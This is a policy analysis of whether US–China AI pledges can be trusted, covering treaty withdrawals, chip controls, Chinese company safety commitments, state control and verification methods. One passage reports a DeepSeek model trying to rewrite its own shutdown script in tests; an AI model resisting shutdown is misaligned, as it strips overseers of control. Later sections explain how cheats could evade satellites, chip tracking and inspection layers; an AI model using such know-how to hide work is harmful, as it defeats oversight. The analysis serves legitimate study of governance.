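The United States broke no promise when it rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, since it had never agreed to the draft. But the rejection ended more than six years of negotiation, and six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Chinese diplomats still cite the rejection as evidence that the United States has something to hide. This is weak evidence, because the Bush administration gave other reasons for the rejection and China had itself resisted intrusive inspections during the talks.

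### Promises that end with a presidency

The American constitution makes reversals likely even when every president is honest. Because two thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, presidents make most international commitments on their own authority. By most counts, more than nine in ten American international agreements since 1939 have been executive agreements, which don't need that vote. The Iran deal was weaker still, because the State Department regarded it as only political commitments. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", and Trump withdrew from it three years later.

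Senate consent does not stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the intermediate-range missile treaty by 93 to 5, yet presidents left both without asking the Senate. The constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. When Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, as Beijing had demanded, several members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case. China has therefore gained from this presidential power as well as suffered from it.

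A country leaving a treaty usually has to give its partner notice, but a country dropping an AI pledge does not. Any promise Trump makes in Miami this month can be relied on for only about 25 months, until the next president takes office. Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report very large training runs lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If China had adopted a matching rule as part of a bargain, it would have been left keeping that bargain alone.

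A partner that learns of a withdrawal at once still cannot recover everything it gave up. Iran could enrich more uranium, but it had already lost years of work. If Chinese companies delayed a generation of models under an American pledge and a new president dropped it, Beijing could order them to restart the next day but could not recover the lost time. A cautious Chinese leader would therefore offer only concessions that are easy to reverse.

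Trump has not publicly renounced Biden's Lima promise on nuclear weapons. That suggests a pledge can outlast the president who made it when it restricts little that his successor wants to do.

### Talks and chip controls together

Biden's main channel for official AI talks produced only one round, in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it yielded no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He also recalls that the single sentence agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. The next official exchange on AI came 28 months after Geneva. Beijing shares the blame for the gap, since it too let months pass under Biden without a second round.

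Over the same period, Washington kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls from October 2022 and argues that they rule out an international system for AI safety. The September dialogue and incident channel are evidence against such a strong claim, because Beijing agreed to both while the controls were in force. But the timing of American measures has repeatedly undercut the summits, as the table shows.

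| Meeting | American action | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tighter limits on exports of AI chips | Four weeks before |
| Lima, November 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need; about 140 more companies blacklisted | 16 days after |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspension of a rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries; permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip | At the summit, and within six weeks |
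| Beijing, May 2026 | Order to cut off foreigners from two Anthropic models | Four weeks after |
| Washington, September 2026 | Security agencies' warning that Chinese firms were copying American models | Two weeks before |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Licences required for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies | Same day |

The order on Anthropic's models covered all foreign nationals, and the company took the models offline worldwide because it could not reliably check who its users were. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, described the order as an echo of Cold War tactics. Washington let the models return on 1 July. The Shenzhen rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as aimed at remote access, closes a route Chinese companies used to rent computing power abroad that they could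 not buy at home. Between the September and November summits, Beijing also protested against U.S. sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

None of these measures broke an American promise about AI, and Washington had never said that talks would end the controls. China takes similar measures, and had announced broad limits on rare earth exports three weeks before Busan. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a government so intent on slowing China's AI industry would propose joint restraint only for safety. According to an essay from Fudan University, the Biden administration promised to control only a few technologies, a "small yard" with a high fence, but then kept adding more.

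American policy has also swung back in China's favour. Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, so reversals happen within presidencies as well as between them. These reversals make both American threats and American promises less credible.

### "Cold War script"

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development on 12 September 2026, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Several Chinese institutions responded within two days, and English-language coverage conflated some of their statements. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony", but the ministry had used that language on 9 September, three days before Amodei published. It was answering the American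 security agencies' accusation that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures but also said it was willing to hold the intergovernmental talks.

The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and its editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's progress and shut it out of global rule-making (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 2026). The foreign ministry's reply was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call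 to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

Beijing had set out firmer terms two weeks earlier through Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account's post said Washington must first prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post described American proposals for control as a way to make China accept an order partly designed by American companies. The demand for equal rules is fair, though Beijing was also setting out a bargaining position before the summit.

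### The fear of permanent second place

Many Chinese researchers and commentators outside the government share the suspicion. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei's essay did predict that its measures would widen that lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another analyst, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

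State newspapers choose which experts to quote, so their agreement proves little about wider opinion. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is better evidence because he wrote it on his own account. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI, and trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share it. He compared Anthropic keeping the most advanced AI to itself with Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the response on Chinese technology forums was overwhelmingly supportive. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts tend to look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot and underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. If so, even an honest American offer could fail in Beijing.

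Li Yuhua's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the most developed version of the fear. Li likens the proposed slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in ancient China at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. If China refuses to join, Li argues, Americans will accuse it of shirking responsibility for safety. If it joins, American methods for testing models and monitoring computing power could become the international rules and limit how fast China could catch up.

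Whether a slowdown would keep China in second place depends on what it limits. Suppose American models are six months of progress ahead. If both countries worked at half speed, the lead would still be six months of progress, but Chinese companies would need a year to reach today's American level. Li is worried about this kind of speed limit. American critics who warn that China would exploit an agreement usually have in mind a cap on capabilities, which would let the trailing country catch up, so both worries could be justified.

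China's recent progress makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept either limit. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. That figure covers only released models on one kind of test, so it may understate the American lead. But countries rarely agree to slow down when they think they are about to catch up. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December.

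### The American reply

American officials can answer that leaving an agreement openly is lawful and gives the other side time to adjust. That is a good defence of the exits from the two missile treaties and the Paris agreement, because Washington followed their withdrawal clauses. It is weaker for the Iran deal, which had no such clause and which the UN Security Council had endorsed, and it does not work at all for the condition on Taiwan arms sales, because that was secret.

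They can also argue that a free press, Congress and the courts make it harder for an American government to cheat in secret. The record partly supports them. Senate investigators exposed the CIA's forbidden stock of toxins after about five years, while Biopreparat stayed hidden for more than 14. No Chinese newspaper could investigate China's intelligence services that way. But five years would be a very long time in AI, and the courts would help only if Congress first turned the pledge into law.

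Even if Beijing accepted all of this, it would still doubt that the next president would keep the promise. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised another difficulty when she asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. American officials have not publicly answered that question. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, which would at least make them depend less on who is president. For more demanding commitments, requiring six months' written notice before withdrawal, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, would give Beijing some of the protection that a presidential pledge lacks.

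## Whether AI companies' safety promises are independent of the state

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in both countries, so they would have to carry out almost any pledge on AI development that the two presidents made. Many of these companies have also made their own safety promises. Each government has to judge whether the other country's companies would keep those promises if their own government wanted them to break them.

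### What Chinese companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would assess the risks of its models and when it might not release one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organisers had approached others. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025.

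In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Singer found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones do not centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches one. He suggests Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy.

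The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and the think tank that announced the commitments belongs to the ministry. Singer adds that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore sign such a pledge partly because it expects the contents to become law. Seventeen signatures also leave out most developers, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models by the Bloomberg Intelligence count in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

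Seven months after signing the December commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies published accounts of how they had carried them out. But according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies may have run other tests privately.

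Some Chinese AI companies have done more on safety this autumn. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of the most serious risks alongside a model, and that Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its latest model closed, which may be safer but also lets it charge for access.

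DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes how it works:

- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given field of risk, such as cyberattacks, may go out after an ordinary safety assessment.
- A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, protective measures and the approval of a new ethics committee before DeepSeek publishes its weights.
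- A model that matches the best closed models needs the same approval, and DeepSeek must also show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own departments, and inviting outside experts is optional. According to Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), when DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it will also test that model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. A week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

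DeepSeek's tiers are weak because they measure each model against what other companies have already released. If a rival published a better hacking model, DeepSeek could publish one almost as good under its lightest rules, so the limit would rise without anyone breaking a promise.

### What Moonshot removed from its model

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and gave unusually clear figures on how much a safety measure had reduced the model's performance. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without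 the cuts.

Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, by Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent. The cuts to the model's hacking skills therefore moved Moonshot from first to second among the open models in its comparison. That is a modest commercial sacrifice, since the previous Kimi model had scored only 33.3 per cent.

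The cuts also addressed a public criticism. That previous model helped British and American government institutes write attack code without objecting when they tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company had reasons to look responsible in Washington.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible to the Chinese government. A week before the release, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding security flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, so the published draft probably did not cause the change, although the company may have known what was coming. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much the state, American pressure and the company's own engineers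 each contributed to the decision.

The comparison also shows that Moonshot trained the more dangerous version, which is less reassuring to Washington. The promise covers only what the company publishes, so it doesn't restrict which models the company keeps or who it might let use them.

### How Beijing can direct a company

The Communist Party's rules call for an organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and Chinese law obliges companies to support it. By the Party's count, about 73 per cent of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually recruits members, organises political study and passes on official priorities. There is no well-documented case of a committee overruling an AI developer's managers on safety, but such a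 case would be unlikely to become public.

The 2017 National Intelligence Law is a more direct threat to a company's independence. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to protect its secrets. Chinese officials point out that the law also requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of companies and individuals, but Chinese courts answer to the Party, so a company that objected would have little chance of winning. The duty of secrecy would also prevent it from telling its customers.

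Registration gives the Chinese state power over which AI systems reach the public. Since 2023, developers of chatbots and image generators for the Chinese public have had to register them with the government. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing, although the tests mainly cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The rules exempt systems not offered to the public, so a secret research project would not need to register.

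State shareholdings are growing. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the nearly $16 billion that DeepSeek raised in October, up from 2 per cent of its first round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, large businesses that may mostly want a return, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls the company. But a state investor can have more influence than the size of its stake suggests. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

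Beijing often doesn't need these formal powers. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 the cyberspace regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. A government that can stop companies from buying chips they want can probably also make them drop a safety rule.

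### Worthless, or easier to enforce

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, takes the pessimistic view, describing Chinese AI laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. It says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chhabra told senators in 2025 that China's military-civil fusion policy explicitly channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter chip controls on them, but its motives do not change the facts about the law and the military purchases.

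On this reading, a Chinese company's promise offers no protection once the state wants something else. If the armed forces asked Moonshot for the version of its model with the hacking skills intact, the company's public promise would not stop them, and complying would not break it.

The same powers could make a Chinese government pledge easier to enforce. Suppose Xi agreed that no company would let AI systems design their successors without people in charge. Beijing could make the rule a condition of registration, investment and access to state computing centres, and few companies would dare to ignore it. The state already has some of the means to enforce such a rule. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human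 control* (2026). In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

Beijing may also want to use these powers in its own interest. Thorbecke argues that even officials who dismiss talk of extinction as American scaremongering have little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten the Party's control.

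The two readings are compatible because they concern different risks. State control helps if a company might cheat for profit against its government's wishes. It hurts if the government itself wants to cheat, because no company could refuse or warn anyone. Beijing could enforce the rule strictly on every well-known developer while exempting one laboratory. Moscow had full control of its biologists in the 1970s and used it to build Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program.

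### Signs of independence

Some Chinese companies have acted before their government did. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments four months before China released its first official framework to mention AI escaping human control. Moonshot made its cuts while Beijing's export rules were still a draft. Neither company was defying the state, though, and it is much easier to take a precaution early than to refuse an order.

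Commercial interests can also make companies more independent of the state, but they can conflict with safety too. In its policy, DeepSeek insists that it will keep publishing weights, which suits the company because its influence abroad depends on free downloads. Liu Xiaojie, who reported on the policy for the partly state-owned business daily Yicai, wrote that it remained to be seen whether companies would strictly keep safety promises they had written for themselves, especially when safety conflicted with profit.

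Public dissent is the hardest evidence of independence to find. DeepSeek neither endorsed Liu Shengyu's blog post attacking Anthropic nor asked him to take it down, according to Zhang. But the post's target was American, and several Chinese media outlets, including Yicai, covered it sympathetically. In the same post, Liu broke off a remark about communism, saying he worried it would not get past the censors. Chinese researchers can evidently speak for themselves about Silicon Valley. A Chinese AI company openly refusing a request from its own government would be stronger evidence, but there is no known case.

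### American companies and Washington

American companies have made and changed safety promises more freely. Seven of them promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would test their models' security before release, and most leading American developers later signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that pausing would help nobody if competitors continued. Seven months later it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators have since started, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He now wants Congress to make such promises law.

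Keeping some recent promises has cost companies money. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, according to Liu Xiaojie's report in Yicai. But these decisions look less reliable from Beijing than from San Francisco, because each company can reverse its own decision without anyone else's approval.

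Washington has also shown that it can overrule a company. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called early government access to new models voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

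In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. Anthropic's refusal to drop these conditions did not stop the government from buying AI elsewhere. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

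In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

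A Chinese official could see in this record an American company that openly refused its own military and continued to operate, which no Chinese AI company has done. The official could also see that the government punished the company for refusing, and might note that Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. If Washington asked for something that Anthropic considered vital to national security, Beijing would have little reason to expect a refusal. The United States can also compel help in secret under a 2008 surveillance law, which gave it the power to make communications companies help collect foreigners' messages under procedures that a secret court approves.

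The important difference is that disputes between AI companies and the state are more likely to become public in the United States. Chinese officials learned about the Pentagon's demands from news reports and court filings, but Americans would be unlikely to learn of a similar dispute in Beijing.

### What a rival government can learn from a promise

A company's promise is most useful to the rival government when it covers a product that outsiders can test. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so American officials can run their own hacking tests on it, whatever they think of the company or the Party. Chinese officials find it harder to test the best American models, because the companies keep the weights private and Anthropic bars Chinese customers.

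Promises also help to show how much capability companies lose by limiting their models. Moonshot found that it could remove some of a model's hacking ability while keeping it strong at coding. If Washington later proposed a shared limit on the hacking skills of open models, Beijing could not easily claim that the limit was technically impossible. Both sides could use Moonshot's figures as a starting point for setting the threshold.

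No American or Chinese company can make promises about work its government requests in secret, or about what another supplier would agree to do. Only a government can make those promises. An American–Chinese pledge on AI development would therefore need to say that neither government will do the forbidden work in its own laboratories or ask any company to do it. This commitment would be as hard to verify as the rest of the pledge, but it would stop either government from presenting its companies' good behaviour as proof of its own.

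## What each side can see of the other's AI development

People who argue against trusting an AI pledge assume that cheating goes unseen. None of the promises Biden, Trump and Xi have made gives either country a right to inspect anything, so for now each government knows only what it can read, buy, photograph or steal.

### What an outsider can read

Chinese analysts can follow much of American AI development through public sources. Reporters covered the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as it happened, and the court filings are public. Listed companies have to describe their main risks to investors. The leading developers publish long safety reports on their models, and outside evaluators publish some of their own findings. Insiders also disclose information, and American law sometimes rewards them for it. People who report securities fraud can collect 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting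 penalties, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion.

The gaps in American openness would help hide cheating. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. They redact sensitive parts of their risk reports. The Trump administration has refused to release information about its framework for testing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists the suppression of whistleblowers among the recent failings of leading AI companies.

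An American analyst has much less to read about China than a Chinese analyst has about the United States. Chinese censors control the press, and there is no independent court or legislature to investigate a secret state project. An engineer who told a foreigner about one could go to prison. Some information still gets out. In February 2024 somebody posted internal files from I-Soon, a Shanghai contractor that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. American researchers have also learned much about Chinese military AI from purchasing notices that the armed forces published, although foreign users have since lost access to some Chinese databases.

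Chinese regulators register and test AI models, so Beijing knows far more about its own industry than Washington does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, considers China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. The test results help Washington only if Beijing shares them.

This asymmetry favours China overall. If both governments promised that people would direct all AI research inside companies, and both secretly broke the promise, the American project would have to stay secret despite reporters, congressional committees, lawsuits and departing employees, while the Chinese one would mainly have to stay hidden from foreign spies. American critics are right that their own government would find it harder to cheat for long.

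The advantage shifts to Washington when a promise covers published models, because Americans can test China's open-weight models for as long as they like, while the best American models stay closed. Such a promise would not cover versions that companies don't release, such as Moonshot's more capable hacking model.

Openness reassures a rival only if the rival believes what it reads. Soviet officials could read American newspapers throughout the 1970s and still told their scientists that the United States had a hidden germ weapons programme. A Chinese analyst who suspects a plot may think an American safety report is part of it.

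### What satellites and chip records could find

Each side can find some evidence of the other's AI development even if the other discloses nothing, because large-scale AI needs chips, electricity and cooling. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia processor released in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat.

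*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how heat gives such a site away. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers or large water chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, so a big array beside a small building looks odd from above. A classifier trained on satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

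Satellites are not much use for finding sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, because these use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. That threshold comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. They may also miss larger ones if a government is trying to hide them. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

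That leaves room for significant AI development. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would carry out about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day and could reach 10^26, the level at which Biden's order required a report, in a little under ten months.

Electricity records would be of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Washington would also have to obtain China's records, which belong mostly to state-owned grid companies.

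Records of chip sales are better evidence, and the United States has a clear advantage in getting them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that three companies make the fast memory that leading AI chips need, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips. These companies are in the United States or in friendly places, so American officials can ask them where their products went.

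Even without official help, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to particular companies. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify many of those, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That sets a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster, but the limit is a hundred times the size of the smallest site that satellites find reliably.

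American export controls may erode this advantage because they push China to make its own chips. If Huawei designs a chip and a Chinese factory produces it, Washington cannot trace it by asking a friendly supplier.

Finding the chips does not reveal what they are used for. The same cluster can answer customers' questions at one time and train a forbidden model at another, and the building will look the same from above. Large projects can also spread their work over several sites, which makes each one less conspicuous.

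Better methods for training AI are even harder to see from outside. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known detection method could find every set of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret research team trying to improve on the leading models would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster.

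A secret AI project would also need researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if a group of them dropped out of sight. A halt in publications can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers publish a great deal, so a sudden silence on one subject would be informative. These clues will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because copies of a model have no public careers whose interruption could be noticed.

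### Checks that need the other side's help

Closer inspection requires the other government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider an arrangement in which one government declares what its AI chips have been used for, and another tries to verify that the declaration is true, that the declared work is allowed, and that nothing has been left out. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the arrangement is about as strong as that one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to run the checks, which they call layers, for projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

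The most revealing method would be to build verification into the AI chips. A chip can have a locked start-up process, called secure boot, that lets it run only approved system software. That software could sign a record showing which code and data had produced which model. But the chips would have to withstand the best hackers in both governments, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If existing chips were not secure enough, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

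Two other layers put the instruments outside the chips, so engineers could add them to existing data centres and design them for security alone. Network taps would copy random samples of the data that chips exchange, and the inspecting government would check whether the samples fitted the declared work. Inspectors would also use sensor measurements, such as power use, to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. They could also rerun randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run on a computer that both governments guard, and compare the results.

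These devices infer what chips are doing from outside, so they have a margin of error and could miss small violations. A sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign parts that sit next to the chips. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get round all three technical layers until much more research is done.

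Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long particular tools would take to design and introduce.

| Tool | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
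| Seals and cameras that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Protected area of a chip that runs only approved code | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-proof device beside a chip that checks its work and can disable it | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They had low confidence in most of these figures and assumed that governments would act with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

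Nothing like that has happened in the two years since. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on devices that sit beside chips, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. Some practical work has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia processors. Amodo also says that the startup Lucid Computing has given a government-funded team of attackers control of the tests on Lucid's equipment, and that the team publishes both failures and successes. Amodo builds these tools, so it has a stake in their success, but a public record of failures would be useful to both governments.

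Scher and Thiergart point out that people can often stand in for missing technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Choussat and Khoja, who want inspectors inside AI companies, think this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, and compare it to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That comparison holds only for sites the inspectors know about.

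The three remaining layers rely on people who know what is happening inside a project. Staff could report violations to the other government or an international body, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could recruit them. All three are cheap and could start at once. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini.

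But a large staff alone does not guarantee that a secret program will be exposed. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, which had thousands of staff, until a director defected. Soviet scientists had no safe way to tell anyone, and Baker and colleagues want to solve that problem for AI staff by giving them regular in-person meetings with inspectors. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum. It is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington signing an agreement that offered its own engineers asylum abroad for informing on it.

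### The draft treaty's provisions

The most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines many of these methods. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek used to train R1, its early 2025 model.

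Governments could not police a limit that low by satellite, because a site with 10,000 H100s could reach it in about three days, so the draft relies on controlling the chips. Governments would look for existing chips through compulsory reports, intelligence, power records and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those sites. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit.

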